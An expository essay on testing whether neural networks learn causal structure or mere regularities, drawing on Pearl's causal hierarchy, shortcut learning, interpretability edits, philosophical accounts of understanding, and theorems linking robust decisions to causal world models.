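# Whether neural network predictions reflect causal understanding: testing robustness under interventions

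## Predicting an outcome and predicting what happens after a change

A neural network is a computer program that learns from examples to turn inputs into predictions. It may predict well because it has learned how the parts of a system affect one another, or because it has learned a pattern that happens to hold in the examples. The two can lead to the same predictions on every familiar case and differ only when something in the system changes. Researchers therefore test which one a network has learned by changing something in the system and checking whether the predictions still hold.

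The difference already shows in a barometer, an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) traces to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. Suppose air pressure is low on 30% of days. A storm follows on 90% of the low-pressure days and on 10% of the others, and the barometer's needle tracks the pressure perfectly. Anyone who sees a low needle should then expect a storm with probability 0.9:

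P(storm | needle low) = 0.9

Now suppose someone opens the case every morning and pushes the needle to "low" with a finger. The pressure stays whatever it was, low on 30% of days and not low on 70%, so the probability of a storm is

P(storm | do(needle low)) = 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34

The do( ) notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and marks a value that someone has set rather than observed. Pushing the needle to "high" also gives a storm probability of 0.34, the overall share of stormy days.

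The same gap appears when the sign is imperfect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) describes a woman whose hidden potassium deficiency makes her likely both to eat bananas and to get migraines. On days when she happens to eat a banana, the probability of a migraine is about 0.65. If she decides to eat one regardless, or decides not to, the probability is 0.26 either way.

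The link between low needles and storms is a *regularity*: a pattern linking inputs to outcomes that holds in the observed data, whatever produces it. A *causal model* describes which variables directly affect which, and how, so that one can compute the result of changing any of them. For the barometer it has three lines:

- pressure is low with probability 0.3
- needle = pressure
- a storm comes with probability 0.9 if pressure is low, and 0.1 if not

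An *intervention* sets a variable from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it. In the model, this replaces the line for that variable with one that sets the new value. "Needle = pressure" becomes "needle = low" and the other two lines stay the same, which gives the 0.34.

Some ways of changing a barometer needle's position do not count as interventions. Woodward (2007), in *Interventionist Theories of Causation in Psychological Perspective*, points out that someone could change it by changing the atmospheric pressure, which would also change the storms, although the needle does not cause them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* adds the case of an experimenter who looks at the pressure first and freely chooses to set the needle to match, which also preserves the correlation between needle and storms. Letting a randomising device choose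 the position avoids both problems. An intervention does not require a person, so the needle rusting in place would also count, provided the rust has nothing to do with the pressure.

The figure of 0.34 depends on the arrows in the model, which the weather records do not determine. Woodward compares two causal structures that produce the same correlations. In the barometer case, the first structure has pressure driving both the needle and the storm, while the second has the needle driving the pressure and the pressure driving the storm. Both fit any records collected by observation alone, but under the second, pushing the needle down would bring a storm with probability 0.9. People reject the second structure because of what they know about barometers.

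### Three levels of question

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl (2018) sorts questions about a system into three levels: association (seeing), intervention (doing) and counterfactual (imagining).

| Level | Question about the barometer | Form | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | The needle is low. How likely is a storm? | P(storm \| needle low) | 0.9 |
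| Intervention | If someone pushes the needle low, how likely is a storm? | P(storm \| do(needle low)) | 0.34 |
| Counterfactual | The needle was low yesterday and a storm came. Would it have come if someone had held the needle high? | P(storm with needle high \| needle low, storm) | 1 |

The counterfactual answer takes three steps. First, we use what happened yesterday to work out the conditions, which were low pressure and everything else needed for a storm. Second, we replace the line for the needle. Third, we run the model again under yesterday's conditions. The storm still comes because the line for storms does not include the needle.

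Other counterfactuals are harder, such as whether yesterday's storm would have come if the *pressure* had been high. Given the percentages, the probability could be anywhere from 0 to about 11%. Low pressure would bring storms on 90% of days and high pressure on 10%, but the days with a storm under high pressure may all be among those 90% (10 out of 90), or none of them may be. Only a fuller model that specifies what else decides whether a storm comes would settle the question.

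Answers at one level do not by themselves settle questions at the next level up. Pearl holds that passive observation alone, however extensive, cannot answer questions about interventions, a limit that a later theorem makes precise. Observation combined with assumptions about the arrows often can, as in the barometer calculation. Pearl also concluded in 2018 that deep learning as a whole was at the level of association, because it optimised a fit to observed data. That conclusion was about the systems of the time and does not apply to a system whose data include the results of actions. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) still lists ordinary supervised learning under association, but it lists multi-armed bandits, programs that learn by trying actions and recording the payoffs, under intervention.

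### What a network may have learned

A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies them by weights, adds the results, and passes the sum through a simple function. The numbers produced by the middle layers for a given input are the network's internal activity. Training adjusts the weights, often billions of them, until the outputs fit the training data. Developers then measure accuracy on held-out data, which are examples of the same kind not used in training. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, takes in a sequence of items such as word fragments, game moves or amino acids. At each layer, it computes how much each position should draw on the others.

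Neural network prediction is, literally, curve fitting. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, shows that a common kind of network amounts to a surface made of flat pieces and fitted to the data. This description applies to every network of that kind, whatever it has learned, so it doesn't settle whether a network's predictions reflect causal understanding. The network could have learned anything from a memorised table to a single connected structure.

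Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, observe that a program could predict the next board state in tic-tac-toe perfectly by looking up the sequence of moves in a table, and that it would be unhelpful to credit this program with a model of the game. By Freeborn's measure, a learner has found a pattern only if its rule and the list of cases the rule fails to cover are together shorter than the raw data. Ten years of barometer records take about 3,650 lines, while the needle rule takes one line and a list of some 365 exceptions. A lookup table is no shorter than the data, and it grows with every new case.

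Brevity does not make a rule causal, however. The needle rule is brief, and it is one regularity and no more.

A network may also hold many local rules. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models did simple arithmetic. When Llama 3 8B computes 226 − 68, one unit that responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180 slightly raises the probability of every number in that range. Other units respond to other patterns, and their combined effects favour 158. The researchers could assign 91% of the 3,200 most important units for each operation to such a rule. They found neither a memorised list of sums nor anything like the column method that children learn.

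The far end is a single connected structure from which many different questions can be answered. The three-line barometer model is an example, since it covers seeing the needle, pushing it, and changing the pressure. Researchers call a structure inside a network a *world model* when it corresponds to the states and dynamics of the network's environment and the network uses it to produce its outputs. Li and colleagues use a somewhat weaker definition, which requires only that the network represent the current state of the world in a form that a simple function can read off. The network need not simulate what actions would do to that state.

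Real networks can be at several of these points at once, or move between them. In grokking, a network first fits its training data perfectly but fails on new cases, then, after much more training, rather suddenly begins to succeed on them. Freeborn argues that networks often do track real structure, but in locally reliable fragments, which he calls fractured understanding.

### Why held-out accuracy cannot settle it

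Two rules for forecasting the weather, one based on a barometer's needle and the other on air pressure, might each be right on 90% of days. Testing them on a thousand held-out days would not distinguish them, because the needle and the pressure agree on those days too. But if a coin flip determined the needle's position each morning, the needle rule's accuracy would drop to 50%, while the pressure rule's would stay at 90%.

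The coin has produced a *distribution shift*, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is later used on. Inputs unlike the training data, such as a high needle on a low-pressure day, are *out of distribution*. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) treats such shifts as the result of interventions, whether or not anyone intended or noticed them. In its example, the number of storks predicts birth rates in Europe reasonably well, but only until an intervention changes the number of storks.

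A *shortcut* is a regularity that gives right answers in the training data but is not part of what the task's designers wanted to measure. To illustrate this, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the positions varied freely. At least three rules fitted the training pictures: shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. People would have chosen shape because of a preference they already had, but nothing in the training data favored it.

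Testing on held-out data reveals when a model is just a lookup table with gaps, because a list of past cases has no entry for a new one, but it does not reveal a complete table like the one for tic-tac-toe. A network can also pass the test with a rule that is narrower than it looks. Freeborn recounts an experiment in which the psychologist Gary Marcus trained a small network to return whatever number he gave it, using only even numbers. The network succeeded on other even numbers nearby but gave nonsense for odd ones.

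A network may learn different shortcuts each time it is trained, so developers may not be able to find a shortcut once and correct for it. For *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained networks for image recognition, medical prediction and language tasks several times over, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed that sets the starting weights. The copies were equally accurate on held-out data but behaved differently on tests that departed from the training data. They call this underspecification, meaning that the training task has many equally good solutions and which one a network learns is partly chance.

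In some cases, a shortcut really does improve a network's score. Surgeons often ink the skin around lesions they find suspicious, so the ink provides information about their judgement that the image of the lesion itself may not. A network has to use the ink to get the best possible score on such pictures. Training it on more pictures of the same kind would only reinforce its reliance on the ink.

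### Three tests that share a name

Researchers use "intervention" for three kinds of test, which answer different questions.

The most direct way to find out whether a network predicts the effects of a change is to change the system or the input, because the researcher then knows exactly what changed. If a network forecasts the weather from barometer data, a researcher can push the barometer's needle, or alter the needle reading in the network's input and leave the pressure reading alone, then compare the new forecast with what should follow. D'Amour and colleagues call the test a contrastive evaluation when it compares matched inputs. The test works only if the right answer is known. Geirhos and colleagues gave networks a picture of a cat with the skin texture of an elephant, and standard networks of the time labelled it an elephant. This shows that those networks relied on texture, but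 it counts as an error only because people define cats by other features. Passing such a test shows only that a network handles the changes someone tried, and a large enough table of experimental results would also pass.

Another test applies the network to a different population, such as data from other places, later years or different instruments. This test is realistic because people will use the network under such conditions, and a relation that holds across many dissimilar populations is more likely to be causal. However, the results are harder to interpret. In a region where pressure is low on 60% of days, the barometer needle rule is still right 90% of the time because the needle still tracks pressure, but the rule fails in a town where the needles stick. A network may therefore pass only because the change in population did not affect the shortcut it relies on. If it fails, the reason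 remains unclear because real populations differ in many ways at once.

In the remaining test, researchers edit the network's internal activity instead of changing the world. They usually start with a *probe*, a small model trained to read a given quantity, such as the position of a piece on a board, from that activity. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, constructed a network in which a probe finds information that plays no part in the output. To test whether the network uses the information, researchers make an *internal edit*, deliberately changing the activity and observing how the output changes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives the usual justification, which is that a network is itself a causal model, with its units as the variables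 and its layers as the equations, and anyone with access can set any of them.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with a network that adds three numbers. A researcher might guess that the network stores the sum of the first two numbers at some location and then adds the third. To test this, the researcher runs the network on 4, 5, 6 and copies the activity at that location, then runs it on 1, 2, 3 and pastes the copy in. If the guess is right, the output changes from 6 to 4 + 5 + 3 = 12.

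*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies Pearl's levels to interpretability research, using the example of a language model that refuses harmful requests. A probe provides evidence at the level of association, which supports the claim that refusal can be read from a certain layer. Editing the activity in that layer provides evidence at the level of intervention, which supports the claim that the edit changes refusal on the prompts tested. Neither method establishes that researchers have found *the* mechanism of refusal, or that the effect will carry over to new kinds of prompt.

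Internal edits also reveal what causes the network's predictions, which may differ from what causes the outcome in the world. Suppose a network forecasts storms from the needle alone. A probe will find the needle's position in the network's internal activity, and editing it there will flip the forecast because the network relies on it. But if someone pushes the needle down, the network will still put the probability of a storm at 0.9, when the correct probability is 0.34.

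## How philosophers separate theoretical from inferential knowledge

A sailor and a meteorologist use a barometer to forecast storms. The sailor relies on the needle because a low reading has usually meant a storm. The meteorologist knows that air pressure moves the needle and brings the storms. They agree when nobody touches the needle, but if someone pushes it down, the sailor still puts the probability of a storm at 0.9, while the meteorologist puts it at 0.34.

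The meteorologist has *theoretical knowledge*, which is knowledge of a connected causal structure from which many different predictions follow. The sailor has *inferential knowledge*, which is knowledge of a conclusion drawn from a reliable sign, without understanding why the sign is reliable. This pair of terms has no standard source in philosophy. The contrast combines several accounts that make much the same distinction in different words.

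The word "inferential" can be misleading, because in ordinary epistemology a belief is inferential if a person holds it on the basis of other beliefs. The meteorologist's forecast is inferential in that sense too, since the meteorologist infers the storm from the pressure. But the sailor's inference is based on a track record, while the meteorologist's is based on an account of what produces storms.

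The philosopher Mark Newman uses "inferential" in nearly the opposite sense. In *An Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding* (2012), he holds that people come to understand a phenomenon by making the right causal and logical inferences about its explanation, and so building a mental model of what is responsible for it. In this sense, the meteorologist has inferential understanding and the sailor has very little.

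### The fact and the reason

Aristotle drew the line in the *Posterior Analytics*, his treatise on scientific knowledge, with an example from astronomy. Stars twinkle and planets do not. One can argue from this to how far away the planets are:

- Heavenly bodies that do not twinkle are near.
- The planets do not twinkle.
- So the planets are near.

One can also argue in the other direction:

- Heavenly bodies that are near do not twinkle.
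- The planets are near.
- So the planets do not twinkle.

Both arguments are valid, and Aristotle thought their premises were true. But only the argument that starts from nearness follows the order of causes, since the planets' nearness keeps them from twinkling. Aristotle says that this argument gives knowledge of the reason, or *why*, whereas the argument that starts from twinkling gives only knowledge of the fact, or *that*. Knowledge of the fact is still useful, because people in Aristotle's time could see whether a light twinkled but couldn't measure the distance to Mars.

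The argument from twinkling is that a body must be near if it does not twinkle, but this ignores the role of air in making stars twinkle. Stars do not twinkle when seen through a telescope in orbit, so an observer who relied on the argument there would conclude that Sirius, more than eight light years away, is as near as Mars.

Eelink, Rückschloß and Weitkämper (2025), in *How Artificial Intelligence Leads to Knowledge Why*, turn Aristotle's distinction into formal logic, building on work by the logician Alexander Bochman. Their running example is a road beside a field with a sprinkler. A sensor turns the sprinkler on when it is sunny, and cloudy weather always brings rain. The causal knowledge consists of five rules:

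- cloudy ⇒ rain
- not cloudy ⇒ sprinkler on
- rain ⇒ road wet
- sprinkler on ⇒ road wet
- road wet ⇒ road slippery

The arrow means "explains", and a reasoner may follow it only forwards. Ordinary logic also allows reasoning backwards. Since the road is slippery only when wet, one may deduce that a slippery road is wet, but the slipperiness doesn't explain the wetness. Some statements, such as those about whether it is cloudy, are starting points that need no explanation.

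A system has knowledge-why of a statement if the rules and starting points guarantee it without any observations. If the statement becomes certain only once the system adds what it has observed, the system has only knowledge-that. For example, a system that observes rain can conclude that the sky is cloudy and the sprinkler is off, but this is knowledge-that because it reasoned backwards from rain to clouds. The system has knowledge-why that the road is wet before it observes anything, because rain wets the road if it is cloudy and the sprinkler does if it is sunny.

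Eelink and colleagues represent an intervention as in the barometer model, by replacing the variable's rules with its new value. Switching the sprinkler off by hand removes the rule linking it to sunshine. Nothing then wets the road on a sunny day, so the system no longer knows that the road is wet. If someone switches the sprinkler on by hand, the road is wet in either weather, but a running sprinkler is no longer a sign of sunshine.

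They argue that a system can predict the effects of such interventions only if it has knowledge-why. The argument depends on their stated assumption that an intervention's effects travel only from cause to effect, so a system counts as knowing a result only if the altered rules give it knowledge-why of that result. This definition already contains much of the conclusion. It also discards every observation. Someone who sees rain and then turns the sprinkler off surely knows that the road will be wet, but the definition does not count this as knowledge for the formal system, because the paper does not cover cases that mix observing with intervening.

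A table of past experiments can also predict the results of interventions, so the formal argument is more convincing if it covers only interventions that nobody has tried. Predicting their results requires knowing which things affect which.

### A hundred sentences learned in two ways

Aristotle's arguments have explicit premises that a person can write down and put in order. A neural network has no such list, and neither does a child who speaks grammatically but cannot state a rule of grammar. Philosophers call this unspoken knowledge *tacit*, and they have had to ask what could make it connected.

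In *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge* (1981), the philosopher Gareth Evans imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates. Every sentence joins one name to one predicate, as in "John is bald" or "Harry is happy", which makes 100 sentences. One could describe what a speaker knows with 100 entries, one for each sentence, or with 21 entries, one for each name, one for each predicate, and a rule for combining them. Both descriptions assign the same meaning to every sentence, so quizzing a fluent speaker on all 100 would not show which description fits.

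The philosopher W. V. Quine had raised this as an objection to talk of tacit rules. He asked what could make one set of rules the set a speaker follows if two sets fit everything the speaker says and the speaker can state neither. Evans replied that the two sets correspond to different facts about the speaker. A phrasebook speaker has 100 unrelated dispositions, one for each sentence, while a word-by-word speaker has 20, one for each word, and each is involved in ten sentences.

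The difference shows when speakers learn or forget something.

| What happens | Phrasebook speaker | Word-by-word speaker |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker learns a new name from one sentence, "Kate is bald" | Understands that sentence | Understands all ten sentences about Kate |
| A brain injury destroys one disposition | Loses one sentence | Loses ten sentences that share a word |
| "Bald" comes to mean "tall" | Must relearn ten sentences one by one | Reinterprets all ten at once |

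Learning and loss were Evans's own tests, and the case of "bald" extends them.

The philosopher Martin Davies turned Evans's idea into a causal requirement. If a description derives the meanings of several sentences from one entry, a single mechanism in the speaker must help produce the understanding of all of them. Davies calls such a process causally systematic.

In 1990 Davies applied the requirement to neural networks and concluded that they could not meet it. He argued that a common mechanism can handle all inputs of one kind only if those inputs share some property that triggers it. Networks of the time represented a word by a pattern of activity that varied with context, so "coffee" in "drinking coffee" and "coffee" in "a cup of coffee" had no exact pattern in common.

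Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can meet a weaker version. She proposes that inputs with similar meanings can produce different patterns, as long as the network places them close together in its space of internal activity, because it then processes them in similar ways. Her example is a small network that completes sentences about landmarks with "Paris" or "Berlin". If the network is causally systematic, one mechanism handles every sentence about the Eiffel Tower, and altering it would change all of those answers. A network that has memorised its examples uses a separate path for each sentence, so altering one path would change only one answer.

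As evidence, Budding cites experiments that Kevin Meng and colleagues published in 2022 on early language models such as GPT-J. They gave a model a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", corrupted its internal activity until it no longer answered "Paris", and restored the activity piece by piece to see which pieces brought the answer back. This pointed to certain middle layers. They then changed the weights in one of those layers so that the model would complete the prompt with "Rome". The new answer mostly carried over to paraphrases of the prompt, while answers about other things mostly stayed the same. A memorising network would have changed its answer only for the edited prompt.

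The evidence has gaps, as Budding acknowledges. Some edits did not carry over to paraphrases, or changed unrelated facts as well. Peter Hase and colleagues (2023) also found that edits in other layers worked about as well, so the tracing method may not find where the model stores a fact, and the fact may not be stored in a single place.

Davies's test can distinguish connected knowledge from a list of memorised answers, but even perfect results would not show whether the connections match the causes in the world. This is because his requirement concerns how the knower is organised. A network that used one mechanism to predict a storm from a hundred different descriptions of a low barometer needle would be causally systematic, but it would still be wrong every time someone pushed the needle down.

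### Explanations that survive interference

James Woodward's interventionist account of causation, which he has developed since the 1990s, holds that X causes Y if, in some circumstances, an intervention on X would change Y or its probability. On this account, explaining an outcome requires being able to say how it would have differed if its causes had been different, not just showing that it was to be expected.

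A regularity can support such answers only if it continues to hold under at least some interventions on the things it relates, a property that Woodward calls invariance. The link between the needle and the storm fails whenever someone moves the needle by hand. The rule that a spring stretches in proportion to the weight on it holds when someone hangs one, two or three weights on the spring, but fails once the load is heavy enough to pull the spring out of shape. Invariance therefore comes in degrees, and Woodward counts such a rule as explanatory within the range where it holds.

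In 2003, Christopher Hitchcock and Woodward defined one explanation as deeper than another if it remains correct under a wider range of interventions on the system it explains. For example, near the ground, and ignoring air resistance, a stone dropped from rest falls about 4.9*t*² metres in *t* seconds. This holds for light and heavy stones and for short and long drops. Newton's theory replaces the measured number 4.9 with half of *GM*/*r*², where *G* is a constant, *M* is the mass of the planet and *r* is the distance from its centre. Someone who knows only the measured number can't predict how far a stone will fall if it is dropped from twice as far from the Earth's centre. Newton's formula gives about 1.2*t*² metres for the start of that fall, and it also covers planets of different mass.

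Depth in this sense is different from breadth. The needle rule is broad because it holds for every working barometer, but it fails when someone opens a barometer and moves the needle.

The example of the planets, which do not twinkle because they are near, shows that even knowledge of the reason can be shallow. "Near bodies do not twinkle" supports the correct prediction that a planet would twinkle if it were moved far enough away, but it doesn't let us predict what would happen if the air were removed. The modern explanation also covers changes to the air. Moving air bends starlight in changing directions. A star looks like a point, so its light flickers, while a planet is near enough to show a small disc, and the flickering from different parts of the disc averages out. Aristotle thought instead that sight itself wavers when it has to reach so far, which wrongly implies that the stars would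 still twinkle for an observer in orbit. A wrong mechanism can therefore lead to false predictions about interventions for which a regularity alone would give no prediction.

In *Gears vs Behavior* (2019), John Wentworth, a researcher who writes about the theory of intelligent agents, gives the example of a closed gearbox. Someone can turn the shaft on one side, record how the shaft on the other side moves, and with enough records predict its movement very accurately. But if the box has a switch that nobody has ever flipped, even a million records contain no information about what the switch does, because it was in the same position throughout. A person who opens the box can see whether the switch slides a larger gear into place or connects to nothing, and can predict the effect of flipping it before anyone does.

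Working out a system's internal mechanism takes effort, and the person who does it may get the mechanism wrong. If nobody ever needs to predict the effect of an intervention, it is better to rely on records of the system's past behavior. Wentworth has compared building models of the mechanism to a capital investment, because it takes more work at the start and becomes useful when new questions come up.

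### Medicine without mechanisms

The philosopher Alex John London doubts that we should always demand a causal explanation. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), London points out that much sound medical knowledge consists of reliable regularities whose mechanism is unknown. Doctors gave aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone found out how it works. They have used lithium to steady patients' moods for decades, and researchers still aren't sure why it works. London draws support from Aristotle, who observed that when we don't fully know the causes, the ability to produce a result and check it can matter more than the ability to explain it. London concludes that demonstrated accuracy should also matter more than explainability for opaque medical software.

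The history of medicine strongly supports this argument, because treatments chosen by reasoning from mechanisms have killed patients. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack raise the risk of death, and the drugs encainide and flecainide suppress them, so doctors expected the drugs to save lives. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, reported in 1991, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo. The doctors had identified a real mechanism but did not know the larger structure it was part of.

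London's examples support the idea that we can have knowledge without knowing the mechanism, but they still involve knowledge of causes. Aspirin differs from a barometer needle because randomized trials have confirmed that taking it makes people feel better. A doctor who prescribes it therefore knows the result of an intervention, which is causal knowledge by Woodward's standard, if not very deep. A program that predicts illness from hospital records may have no such trials to support it. Its accuracy on past patients would show that the signs it uses are reliable, as the needle is, but not what would happen if someone acted on them.

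In 1971 the pharmacologist John Vane showed that aspirin blocks the production of prostaglandins, which contribute to pain, fever and inflammation and also help protect the stomach lining. This mechanism explained why the same drug eases headaches, lowers fevers and upsets the stomach, and it allowed chemists to predict the effects of other drugs with the same action. The discovery did not change how well aspirin worked for the use doctors had already tested.

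### What machines might understand

Two recent philosophical accounts ask how much of this a neural network can have. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, start from the view that to understand something is to grasp how its parts connect. They distinguish three tiers according to what the network has connected:

- *Conceptual understanding* connects the many appearances of one thing. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic found a direction in the internal activity of Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 language model, that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in text, in several languages and in pictures. When they forced it to ten times its normal maximum, the model said that it was the bridge.
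- *State-of-the-world understanding* connects concepts into facts, and at its best keeps those facts up to date as things change. Beckmann and Queloz's main case is a network that follows the board in the game of Othello.
- *Principled understanding* connects many facts through one rule that generates them.

Their example of the top tier is a small transformer that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained in 2023 to add numbers modulo 113, where numbers start again from 0 after 112, as hours do on a clock, so that 55 + 71 = 126 becomes 13. The training data contained part of the addition table but not the rule. The network soon memorised its examples, and after around 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on unseen sums rose sharply to nearly 100%, a delayed improvement known as grokking.

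When the researchers took the network apart, they found that it had turned addition into rotation. It represents each number as an angle, so that *a* is *a*/113 of a full turn, and it combines the two angles with formulas from school trigonometry, such as cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*. To score a possible answer *c*, it rotates back by *c* and checks how close it has come to the starting point:

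score(*c*) = cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113)

The right answer brings the rotation back to the start and scores 1. Sums above 112 need no special treatment, because a full turn changes nothing. The number *k* sets how fast the angle moves round the circle. With *k* = 1, the wrong answer 14 scores 0.998 for the sum 55 + 71, almost as much as the right answer, 13. With *k* = 30, the score of 14 drops to about −0.1, but another wrong answer, 62, scores 0.998. The network adds up the scores from five circles with different speeds, and only the right answer scores high on all five.

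Nanda and colleagues also ran what amounts to Evans's test of loss. At various points in training, they disabled the rotation circuit to see how the network performed on memory alone, and disabled everything else to see how the circuit performed by itself. The circuit formed while the memorised answers were still in place. Accuracy on new sums jumped later, as the training procedure's penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers.

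By Evans's and Davies's standards, this knowledge is as connected as knowledge can be, because one mechanism produces all 12,769 sums. But numbers have no causes, and nobody can change what 55 and 71 add up to, so there are no interventions on the sums for the network to predict. Principled understanding, as Beckmann and Queloz define it, requires a compact rule behind the facts, but that rule need not be causal.

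Large language models are much less tidy than this small network. Beckmann and Queloz describe them as a "motley mix" of mechanisms that work side by side, ranging from memorised text and crude rules of thumb to real principles. Merullo and colleagues (2025) found evidence of this mix by removing the parts of a model that matter for only a few inputs each. The model became much worse at reciting text and answering factual questions from memory, but its logical reasoning remained mostly intact. Even when a model has a good mechanism, that mechanism may not determine the answer. Models contain a circuit that handles the form of a logical argument correctly, but they are less likely to accept a valid argument if its premises sound absurd, because other mechanisms react to the content. We therefore cannot tell from correct answers alone, even across many tests, which mechanism produced them.

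Freeborn covers some of the same ground, including modular addition, but describes what a system must do instead of sorting its mechanisms into tiers. A system understands some property of a target if it meets four conditions:

- It contains a model that is good enough for the purpose.
- The model tracks the property without memorising it.
- Fixed conventions, which Freeborn calls bridge principles, link parts of the model to parts of the target. In the addition task, one convention is that a certain input symbol stands for the number 55.
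- The system can use the model to work out the property for itself.

The condition that a system must work out its answers excludes those that only a researcher's probe can read off the network's activity. Freeborn's example of a doughnut-shaped surface is a hard case for this condition. A small network learned the surface from 262,144 separate points, and the shape it learned had one hole, although nothing in its training mentioned holes. Counting the hole required extra software, which the paper treats as part of the system in one place and as the investigator's tool in another.

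To test for memorising, Freeborn proposes changing things that should not affect the property and checking whether the predictions stay the same. The tester has to choose which changes to include. A network that forecasts storms from a barometer needle will fail if the tester includes pushing the needle, because the forecast changes and the weather does not. The same network will pass if the tester thinks only of changes such as a different style of dial.

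The two accounts also differ in scope. Beckmann and Queloz write about language models, which Freeborn sets aside, arguing that one would first have to show that they understand language and then, separately, that this gives them an understanding of the world. Freeborn also compares networks with an ideal of scientific understanding, in which a few explicit principles, tied to a more basic theory, cover many phenomena. The fractured understanding Freeborn finds in most networks falls short of this ideal.

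Neither account makes causal knowledge a condition of understanding. Freeborn does say that causal understanding would require a model that tracks P(storm | do(needle low)) and not only P(storm | needle low), but leaves the subject for later work.

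## What good decisions under many interventions prove about an agent

The barometer records fit more than one causal model, so they do not settle what an intervention would do. The *causal hierarchy theorem* shows that, in almost every system, complete information at one of Pearl's three levels (association, intervention and counterfactual) likewise does not settle every question at the next level up. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021) proved the theorem in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*.

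According to a later theorem, if an agent decides well under a wide enough range of interventions, a researcher can work out the causal model from its decisions alone.

### The same records, opposite effects

Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate the gap with an imaginary drug. A quarter of patients are naturally resistant to a disease. Of the resistant patients, 95% have high blood pressure, and none of the other patients do. Doctors prescribe the drug to 90% of patients with high blood pressure and 10% of the rest. The drug helps resistant patients and harms everyone else:

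| | Survival with the drug | Survival without it |
|---|---|---|
| Resistant patients | 100% | 70% |
| Other patients | 0% | 30% |

The drug looks excellent in the hospital's records because most of the people who take it are resistant. But if health officials gave it to everyone, only the resistant quarter would survive, fewer than would survive if nobody took it.

| | Seeing | Doing |
|---|---|---|
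| Drug | P(survive \| drug) = 0.74 | P(survive \| do(drug)) = 0.25 |
| No drug | P(survive \| no drug) = 0.32 | P(survive \| do(no drug)) = 0.40 |

Suppose the records list only the drug, blood pressure and survival. A different causal model would produce exactly the same records. In this model, 29% of patients take the drug for reasons unrelated to their health. The drug *causes* high blood pressure in 74% of them, while 3% of the other patients have it anyway. Survival depends on the drug and blood pressure, and with suitable survival rates, every combination of the three is as common as before. But the patients who take the drug are now no different beforehand from those who don't, so giving it to everyone would raise survival to 74%.

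More records would not help the hospital choose between these models, because they would only give more precise estimates of the same percentages. "Almost every system" means that if someone picked a causal model at random, with the probability spread smoothly over all the possible percentages, the chance of picking one whose observations answer every question about interventions would be zero.

Observation is still useful to someone who already knows some of the arrows. Suppose the doctors know that they prescribe the drug because of high blood pressure, and that nothing else about the patients affects the prescription. They can then look at patients with high and normal blood pressure separately. Everyone with high blood pressure who took the drug survived, compared with 1.6% of those with normal blood pressure. Weighting these figures by the size of each group gives

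0.2375 × 1 + 0.7625 × 0.016 = 0.25

which is the right answer. Bareinboim and colleagues quote a motto of the philosopher Nancy Cartwright for this: "no causes in, no causes out".

### From records to decisions

An agent might not need a whole causal model to decide well. The health officials, for instance, only need to know whether more people survive with the drug or without it. A network might also adapt to new conditions through rules of thumb or tendencies built into its design, without learning what causes what.

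An older result, the good regulator theorem that Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970, is often cited as proof that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, point out that it establishes much less. It states only that some optimal controller acts as a fixed function of the system's state, and that function could be trivial. They set out to prove a stronger result, using the following terms:

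- A *causal influence diagram* is a causal model with two additions: a decision that the agent makes, and a utility, which is a number that scores the result.
- A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing a decision on the basis of what it observes.
- *Regret* is how far the agent's average utility falls below that of the best possible policy.
- A *local intervention* changes a variable in a way that depends only on that variable's own value. Examples are fixing a temperature at 20 degrees, raising it by 2 degrees, or turning every yes into a no. Hiding some of the agent's inputs also counts.
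- A *mixture* carries out one intervention with probability *q* and another with probability 1 − *q*.

Local interventions are well defined whichever way the causal arrows point, so researchers can use them in a test without assuming the structure they hope to find. A researcher tells the agent which intervention or mixture of interventions is in force, and the agent responds with a policy without practising under the new conditions.

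Richens and Everitt prove three theorems under two assumptions about the task. The first is that the decision does not change anything in the environment that affects the utility, just as a weather forecast does not change the weather. The second is that no single decision is best in all circumstances. If one were, the agent could always choose it without knowing anything.

**Theorem 1.** If an agent has zero regret under every mixture of local interventions, its policies exactly determine the causal model's arrows and probabilities for every variable that directly or indirectly affects the utility. This includes variables that matter only because the agent observes them, such as a barometer needle.

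**Theorem 2.** If the agent's regret is never more than δ, its policies determine an approximate causal model. When δ is small, the errors in the model's probabilities grow in proportion to it. The model may leave out weak arrows, but it contains no false ones.

The converse also holds (Theorem 3). Anyone with the complete causal model can compute the best policy under any of these interventions, and for any other utility that depends on the same variables. If the model is slightly wrong, regret grows in proportion to the error.

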